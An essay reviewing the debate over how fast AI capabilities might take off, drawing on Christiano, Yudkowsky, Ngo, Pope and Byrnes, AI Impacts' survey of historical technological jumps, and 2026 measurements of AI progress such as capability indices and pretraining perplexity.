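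Ngo put a 40% probability on culture being of little use to an animal until its other abilities are nearly human. If learners copy a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes through ten people on average before one gets it wrong. At 95% it passes through 20, and at 99% it passes through 100. A small improvement in copying could therefore make culture far more valuable. One reader objected that some skills are easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species can pass on might still grow smoothly. Ngo agreed that the argument was not conclusive, but thought accurate copying would matter more where one skill builds on another.

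Ngo gave the remaining 15% to the possibility that culture requires abilities too complex for chimpanzees to acquire. Both this and the copying argument favour a fast takeoff, because an AI might gain an important skill quickly once it had the prerequisite skills. Ngo's guesses therefore total 55% against Christiano and 45% for him, a nearly even split.

To make the question more intuitive, he imagined breeding monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano would expect that progress to be much smoother than in human history, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting it to be about as smooth.

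On the second question, Ngo pointed out that AI researchers had once dismissed neural networks, the technology behind modern AI, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version. When researchers overlook an idea like this, delay can make the eventual jump in ability larger. Suppose a system's ability is the square root of its computing power, and an unnoticed idea would make ability equal to computing power. With 100 units of computing power, the idea takes ability from 10 to 100. If nobody finds it until there are 10,000 units, it takes ability from 100 to 10,000. Ideas and computing power might instead substitute for each other, in which case steadily growing computing power would smooth out progress. Ngo was very uncertain which was true, but thought the field was moving towards the case in which delay makes jumps larger.

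Ngo also questioned whether developers select for usefulness. They write a training procedure, which then shapes the network. If usefulness is hard to measure, they may train for something easier to measure and hope that other abilities follow, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, a language model trained to predict text. Any ability they are not training for could then change abruptly, as Christiano said of evolution. I find this the most damaging of Ngo's points, since he can make it while accepting all of Christiano's account of chimpanzees.

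Christiano answers that people who use an AI as a tool can do for themselves whatever it does badly. An AI with uneven abilities can therefore still be worth paying for, whereas an animal with such uneven abilities dies. Developers would therefore notice partial successes that natural selection would have eliminated.

A commenter multiplied Ngo's figures and got only a 15% chance that Christiano's reply holds (0.5 × 0.3), assuming it needs a yes to both questions and the answers are independent. Ngo became only slightly more inclined to expect a fast takeoff, because he was criticising a reply to an analogy, and each further step made it less certain that the argument was still about the right thing.

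Another commenter thought "oversight" was the wrong word for what happened in evolution. A physics student might take up abstract algebra for a research problem and learn it quickly because of her years of physics. Her algebra would improve suddenly while her physics improved steadily, but nobody would say she had been studying algebra badly until then. On this view, all that matters is that developers keep judging AI by its usefulness, not whether they are cleverer than natural selection.

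### Culture and the speed of learning

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), Quintin Pope offers a more specific explanation of the human leap. He starts from the fact that most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Only genes carry much information to the next generation, and they change slowly. Human culture lets some of the learning survive.

He estimates the difference by assuming that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while the species' genes go through one round of selection. Even if only one part in 10,000 of the learning survives, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. The estimate treats one brain update as equal to one generation of selection, which is little more than a guess, but culture would still be far ahead even if the guess were wrong by a large factor.

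AI training does not waste learning on a comparable scale. Developers put most of their computing power into one large model, rather than running billions of steps of learning, deleting the result and keeping only a slight change to the design. They usually train each new model from scratch, but each uses several times as much computing power as the last. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest (0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 and so on), so recovering everything they learned would add little.

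One critic doubted the biology in Pope's account of why humans pulled ahead, because animals already pass on information outside their genes, through teaching, hormones, inherited microbes and structures such as beaver dams. With so many routes available, the critic argued, it would be surprising if such a large gain had gone unused for so long. The objection weakens Pope's account, but it does not restore the analogy with AI, which would need some other unused gain of similar size.

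Pope did not rule out a fast takeoff. He thought progress could accelerate sharply around the time AIs contribute more to AI research than people do, or if AIs start gathering their own training data. He expected either change to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture, and argued that we should study both directly, without using evolution even as an illustration.

### Yudkowsky's answers in 2021

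In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay section by section in an online chat. He granted that progress towards general ability would look somewhat different if people were aiming for it. But he argued that selection for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals had added a fairly small number of genes to an ape and produced a brain that could also design nuclear power stations. He took this to show that, whatever selection was favouring, brain designs this capable exist and are close to much weaker ones.

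That is a good answer to the view that the human case teaches us nothing, but it does not settle which designs developers will find first. Yudkowsky agreed that the first general AI might well be weaker than a human. He denied that it would need years to become much stronger, since its owners could give it 100 times as much computing power.

Yudkowsky also rejected the idea that a technology with 95% of another's ingredients should have at least 10% of its impact. He said that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had most of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. His other examples included AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players. Christiano replied that Go programs improved abruptly because a large laboratory took over from individual programmers. He didn't expect a similar jump once an industry had spent trillions of dollars on AI. Yudkowsky thought the decisive prototype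 might still come from a part of the field where few people had invested.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about self-improvement in the same way. Christiano imagined AI research doubling its speed in 12 months, then again in six, then in three. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, the total time approaches 24 months, so the takeoff is continuous but extremely fast. Christiano said an AI that could foom in a month would exist years before any that could do it in a day. Yudkowsky pointed to the reactor's threshold in reply, and said that a mediocre self-improver might come a month or an hour before a great one.

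Yudkowsky objected that the output test mostly measures how quickly people adopt things. Designing a vaccine can take a day, while getting permission to sell it takes far longer. Regulation holds back housing and other medicine as well, so an AI could be capable of transforming the economy well before anyone allowed it to. He expected growth of around 5% a year to continue until an AI killed everyone. Output would then never double in four years, whether the AI's ability had jumped or risen smoothly.

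The objection is sound as far as it goes, but it leaves Yudkowsky's own view difficult to test. Christiano asked for predictions about Codex, OpenAI's coding model. He expected its income to be modest at first and then grow steadily, perhaps doubling every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or leapt ahead within two. Christiano complained, fairly, that someone who predicts so little in advance should not claim that events have proved him right.

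In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) proposes a different measure. If AI could do all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries, robotics and spacecraft, how many years of progress at the old human pace would those fields make in one calendar year? This reflects AI's abilities more directly than total output does, though factories and experiments would still limit progress.

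### Thresholds and new kinds of AI

By 2025 Yudkowsky's side no longer relied on a sudden event in prehistory. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that ancestral brains got slightly bigger and better one step at a time and that the changes "weren't sudden". It argues that a threshold effect turned this gradual growth into an enormous difference in what humans could do. This account fits the fossil record far better than the "very sharp event" proposed in 1998.

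The supplement acknowledges that little is known about the threshold. It might have been communication, abstract thought or a mixture of abilities that all had to be good enough at once. Language and science might not work as thresholds for AI, because AI systems have had some knowledge of both from the beginning. Size alone has not been decisive so far either. By the supplement's figures, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion adjustable numbers and GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion, though the second figure is an unofficial estimate. That 1,200-fold growth equals about five fourfold increases in a row, each as large as the difference between a chimpanzee's brain and ours. Christiano's reply also still applies, since a threshold in an ability that evolution was not selecting for need not appear when developers are working hard to improve an ability. The book's main argument does not depend on how this debate is settled,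 because Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to be fatal however quickly it arrives.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI modelled on the brain, argued in 2025 that a jump in AI ability would come from a different source. He thinks human intelligence rests on a fairly simple learning method that language models lack and researchers have not yet found. As evidence, he notes that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units. Humans also went from living on the savannah to farming and building computers and rockets with no change in the brain's design.

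Byrnes expects that once someone finds the method, it will go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent within two years, and possibly within a single training run. He guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take no more than 30 person-years of research. This would not require a self-improving AI. Christiano might say that developers would use every easy early advantage, such as speed or copying, to make up for other weaknesses. Byrnes replies that something must then hold progress back for years, and he cannot see what.

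Byrnes conceded that very profitable technologies rarely depend on one sudden breakthrough. But he pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that remained unproved despite a million-dollar prize. He argued that a proof can take a great deal of work to find and still turn out to be simple. He also wrote that language models learn mainly by imitating human text, which naturally limits them to existing human knowledge. One reader doubted this, because developers can also train the models on problems whose answers a computer can check, even when nobody knows the solution in advance.

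Christiano's forecast has become much more urgent. Nichols (2026), in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, reports that he expects AI itself to accelerate progress. That November he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises him as seeing a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can. Christiano wants them to pause work on better algorithms until their security and safety methods catch up.

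World output has not come close to doubling in the past four years. If such an AI arrived in 2027 and output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's 2018 test, even if AI's abilities had improved smoothly throughout.

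## Jumps in the history of technology and in AI measurements

Christiano argued that whatever people are trying to improve tends to improve gradually. If so, the history of technology should contain few jumps in the things people care about most. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, spent several years looking for such jumps and their causes.

### Measuring a jump in years

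According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected about 90 suggestions from friends, from questions on Facebook and Quora, and from readers hoping for a bounty. They then searched for figures and chose what to measure largely based on what they found. For the cotton gin, a machine that pulls the seeds out of cotton, they could have measured the cotton cleaned per worker per day, the cost of cleaning it or even the number of injuries.

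At each new data point they extended the earlier trend, usually as a straight line or as constant percentage growth, and worked out how far ahead of it the new value was:

jump in years = (new value − expected value) / yearly progress

In AI Impacts' example, a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 units a year, so five years later it should be at 610. If it is at 800 instead, the jump is (800 − 610) / 2, or 95 years of progress at the earlier rate. For percentage growth, the same formula is applied to the logarithms of the values. A long standstill followed by a return to the trend does not count as a jump, because the expected value keeps rising during the standstill. AI Impacts recorded jumps of more than ten years, classed those of over a hundred as large, and called a jump robust if a researcher judged that it clearly broke from an established trend.

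Nuclear weapons are the best-known case. Explosives can be compared by how many kilograms of TNT are needed to match one kilogram of each. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), this figure rose from about 0.5 to about 2 over roughly a thousand years, or one doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, scored about 4,500. That is another 11 doublings, so these round numbers give a jump equal to about 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more precise data and gives about 7,000 years. Using a linear trend, or one that leaves out early gunpowder, still gives more than 3,000 years.

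Early nuclear weapons brought no such jump in explosive power per dollar. One early bomb cost about $335 million to make in 2014 dollars, or $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,500. The comparison is rough, and it makes the older weapons look cheaper than they were because it counts only the explosive inside them. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* also finds the wartime costs comparable, but estimates that by 1950 nuclear bombing cost about a tenth as much per death as firebombing.

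AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for improvements and there are many small ones to find. Christiano holds a similar view. But hardly any physicists thought nuclear weapons were possible until a few years before their use, so nobody had been able to search for improvements before then.

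Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that the jump in explosive power also had little to do with the threshold in Yudkowsky's reactor analogy. The bomb was much more powerful than TNT because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones.

### The ten large jumps

By April 2020 the project covered 37 trends by Grace's opening count, or 38 by the summary's. Ten events had clearly put a technology more than a century ahead of its trend, and five more had put one ten to a hundred years ahead. Another 48 had put one more than ten years ahead, but the earlier trends were too short, sparse or erratic for this to be remarkable. The sizes below come mostly from the project's main page, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in April 2020.

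| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of an Atlantic crossing | 351 |
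| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

The first transatlantic flight shows how a threshold can produce a jump in level. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909, but it could not cross an ocean. Planes got faster for 16 years without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. Once their range reached about 1,600 miles, the record reflected all of that progress at once, and the first crossing was around four times as fast as the best liner.

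Transatlantic missiles could not have started out slow, because a missile that coasts for most of its flight must travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The record for a crossing in 1945 was 288 knots. Grace thinks anyone watching rockets improve could have predicted this jump.

Other jumps happened because someone decided to pay for them. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that large would be good. It never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. Germany built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians, and such a gun may have been feasible long before anyone wanted one. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably a sharp increase in spending on explosives research, although it also depended on a recent discovery in physics.

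Most of this fits Christiano's expectation. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend in 16 trends in product features that are desirable but not the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. The other 22 trends averaged 0.7. Six trends came closer to measuring what a product is for, such as the cotton cleaned per worker per day, and these had two jumps in total, neither large. Six trends are too few to prove much. The telegraph fits his expectation less well, since people wanted faster news and celebrated the first cable in the streets. But the cable was a very limited improvement. It took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

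Jumps often came with changes in growth rate. Grace saw a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. The annual rise in airspeed records went from 16 miles an hour to 129. But after the tallest pyramid, nobody built anything higher for nearly 4,000 years. Grace described the link between jumps and changes in growth rate as a quick observation that needed checking.

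Some of the link may come from the method. Suppose progress speeds up from 2 units a year to 20, and the next measurement comes ten years later. The value has risen by 200 units instead of the 20 expected from the old trend, so the formula gives a 90-year jump, although progress never exceeded 20 units a year. The old trend is still the baseline because AI Impacts generally switches to a faster one only after two surprising points in a row. Sparse records, like widely spaced fossils, can therefore make a change in growth rate look like a jump in level.

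The number and size of jumps also depend on the curve used for the trend. The cargo capacity of Royal Navy warships shows 11 jumps between 1637 and 1876 if the trend is a straight line or constant percentage growth. With a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a particular date, it shows none, and the *Great Eastern* is 11 or 13 years ahead of the trend instead of 400.

### From past jumps to the odds for AI

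About 32% of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts treats this figure as a loose upper bound on the rate for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that they thought likely to contain jumps. Several famous advances produced no jump. When penicillin was introduced, US deaths from syphilis did not fall abruptly enough to count as a jump under the method used. AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, was less than ten years ahead of the previous trend, though that trend was very short. The best chess programs never jumped ten years ahead of their trend between 1984 and 2018.

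Nuño Sempere, who had made an independent study of ship sizes, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors were presumably not looking for jumps. After reading about each one, Sempere judged that 19 had seen a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the 50 technologies (24%) had seen a big discontinuity. Sempere guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving four in 50, or roughly 10%.

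An AI Impacts researcher checked that guess against the group's own work. The group had studied eight of the same technologies and found jumps in three of the seven that Sempere had listed as plausible big cases. That is close to a third, though the sample is tiny and the categories, which include both robotics and condoms, are uneven.

For AI, Sempere raised the figure to about 30% and put the chance of a jump at 2% a year if AI is a technology that jumps. These estimates imply a 5% to 6% chance of a jump over ten years (0.3 × (1 − 0.98^10)). Sempere said the adjustment was not principled and might change a good deal with more thought.

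In its discussion of human-level AI, AI Impacts describes the base rate of large jumps as "extremely low" and finds no convincing reason to raise it for AI, though it considers the question open. At that stage, it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. By 2020, Grace thought jumps were more common than they had first seemed, but still not that common.

One argument for treating AI as special is that its owners could run a vast number of copies as soon as they had one human-level system. AI Impacts replies that all software can be copied this way. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying could therefore make a jump larger, but could hardly cause one.

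The base rate also leaves out measures that begin at zero, because the first instance of anything, such as the first roller coaster, is infinitely far ahead of the earlier trend. This exclusion could matter if the first human-level AI does something that nothing else has done. AI Impacts expects any important new ability to also show up in a broader measure, such as how well people can turn resources into profit. This reply is sensible, but it means that whether a jump is found depends on which broader measures someone has thought to track.

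One critic rejected the whole exercise, arguing that with enough measures to choose from, somebody could find one that rose smoothly through even the most abrupt takeoff. A physicist in the early 20th century would have learned more about the coming atomic bomb from the masses of atoms than from any trend in explosives. The complaint is fair when people pick the measure afterwards, but weaker when they fixed it in advance.

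Sudden spending is less likely to cause a large jump in AI than it was in ships. In 2020 a commenter on Sempere's estimate imagined a secret trillion-dollar project, when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. The computing power used in the largest training runs had recently been doubling every three or four months. Even with 10,000 times the spending, which equals about 13 doublings, the project would have been less than four years ahead.

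### AI progress in 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In its November 2026 newsletter, it gave Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, a record score of 174, up from the previous high of 169. Epoch AI puts the trend in record scores at 14 points a year, so even if the whole 5-point rise was unexpected, it equals about four months of progress. The trend line had reached 168 by then, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend. The score is near the top of the range, 164.5 to 174.1, in which Epoch AI expected 90% of new records to fall.

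The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a bigger jump. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, compared with about 134.3 expected from the older trend. At the old pace of 6 points a year, o1 was 1.4 years ahead of the trend. The pace then more than doubled, and Epoch AI (2026) still estimated it at 14 points a year in November.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures and tested how well they predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best fit was a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by a trend two or three times as steep. Grace had noticed the same combination in older technologies. But several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, and the three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.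 The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration.

None of these jumps comes near ten years, but almost no jump could on a trend this fast, where ten years of progress is 140 points. LLaMA-7B, a small model that Meta released in February 2023, scores 96. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 78 points more, which is less than six years of progress at the current pace. A company could release a model as far above Claude Fable 5.2 as that model is above LLaMA-7B, and AI Impacts' method would not record a jump. The method suits trends in which decades pass between records, but it would miss many events that people living through them would call sudden.

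Combining several companies in one trend can also mislead. The blogger nostalgebraist, writing in November 2026 in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The overall record did not speed up twice, because Anthropic was catching up during its own acceleration. On this reading, Anthropic's models may have sped up later because the company began using the same training methods later, not necessarily because AI was accelerating the research.

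METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has plotted Anthropic's models on a similar index. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph and argued that a jump with the Mythos models, Anthropic's largest, fits the data well if the slope also becomes 1.63 times as steep, whereas a jump alone does not. With so few models, it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the jump and how much from the steeper slope.

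Pretraining loss shows a much sharper change. Language models first learn to predict text, and loss measures how badly they predict text they have not seen. Perplexity expresses this as a number of equally likely options, so a model with a perplexity of 3 is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among three. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record and proposed perplexity as a common measure for AI developers.

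Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined results for 13 OpenAI models tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the rates correspond to yearly drops in perplexity of 2% and 14%.

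This is a change in growth rate, since the fitted line changes slope but has no gap. How sudden it looks depends on how often someone measures it. Nine months at the new rate bring as much progress as more than five years at the old one. If OpenAI had released nothing during those nine months, AI Impacts' formula would give a jump of about 4.6 years, and after 20 months without a release, the jump would be more than ten years.

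The bend may have a mundane cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that a model code-named Spud then delivered the results of two years of research at once, around March 2026. If so, the earlier trend was unusually slow, and some of the sevenfold difference is catch-up. gw does not claim to have proved this, but it requires no new source of progress, so it should be the default explanation unless another fits the evidence better.

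The ECI shows no such bend in early 2026. One reason may be that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). METR has suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models also differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

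### Famous proofs as a threshold effect

In 2026 AI systems proved several famous conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis, which was Byrnes's example. A count of such proofs would show a very abrupt change, but the AI's underlying ability need not have jumped, because a proof either works or fails. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time succeeds about once in 440 attempts. At 99% it succeeds about once in seven or eight, and at 99.9% about four times in five.

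The list of famous open problems also has a sharp threshold, because it includes only problems that mathematicians have not been able to solve. An AI slightly weaker than the best mathematicians may solve none of them, while a slightly stronger one may solve several in quick succession. Planes passed a similar threshold in 1919, when they first flew across the Atlantic.

The steady rise of the ECI supports the threshold explanation. But loss began falling faster early in the same year, so faster growth in ability may explain some of the proofs. A better test would plot success on unsolved problems against perplexity. If success climbs steeply over a narrow range of perplexity, the threshold explanation is right, however fast the models moved through that range. Perplexity is a natural choice given Pachocki's view that most other techniques are ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes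 from learning to predict data.

According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a similar burst of breakthroughs in AI training algorithms as early as 2027. Unlike a proof of a famous conjecture, better training algorithms would by themselves improve the next model, so a threshold effect in algorithm research could also raise the growth rate.
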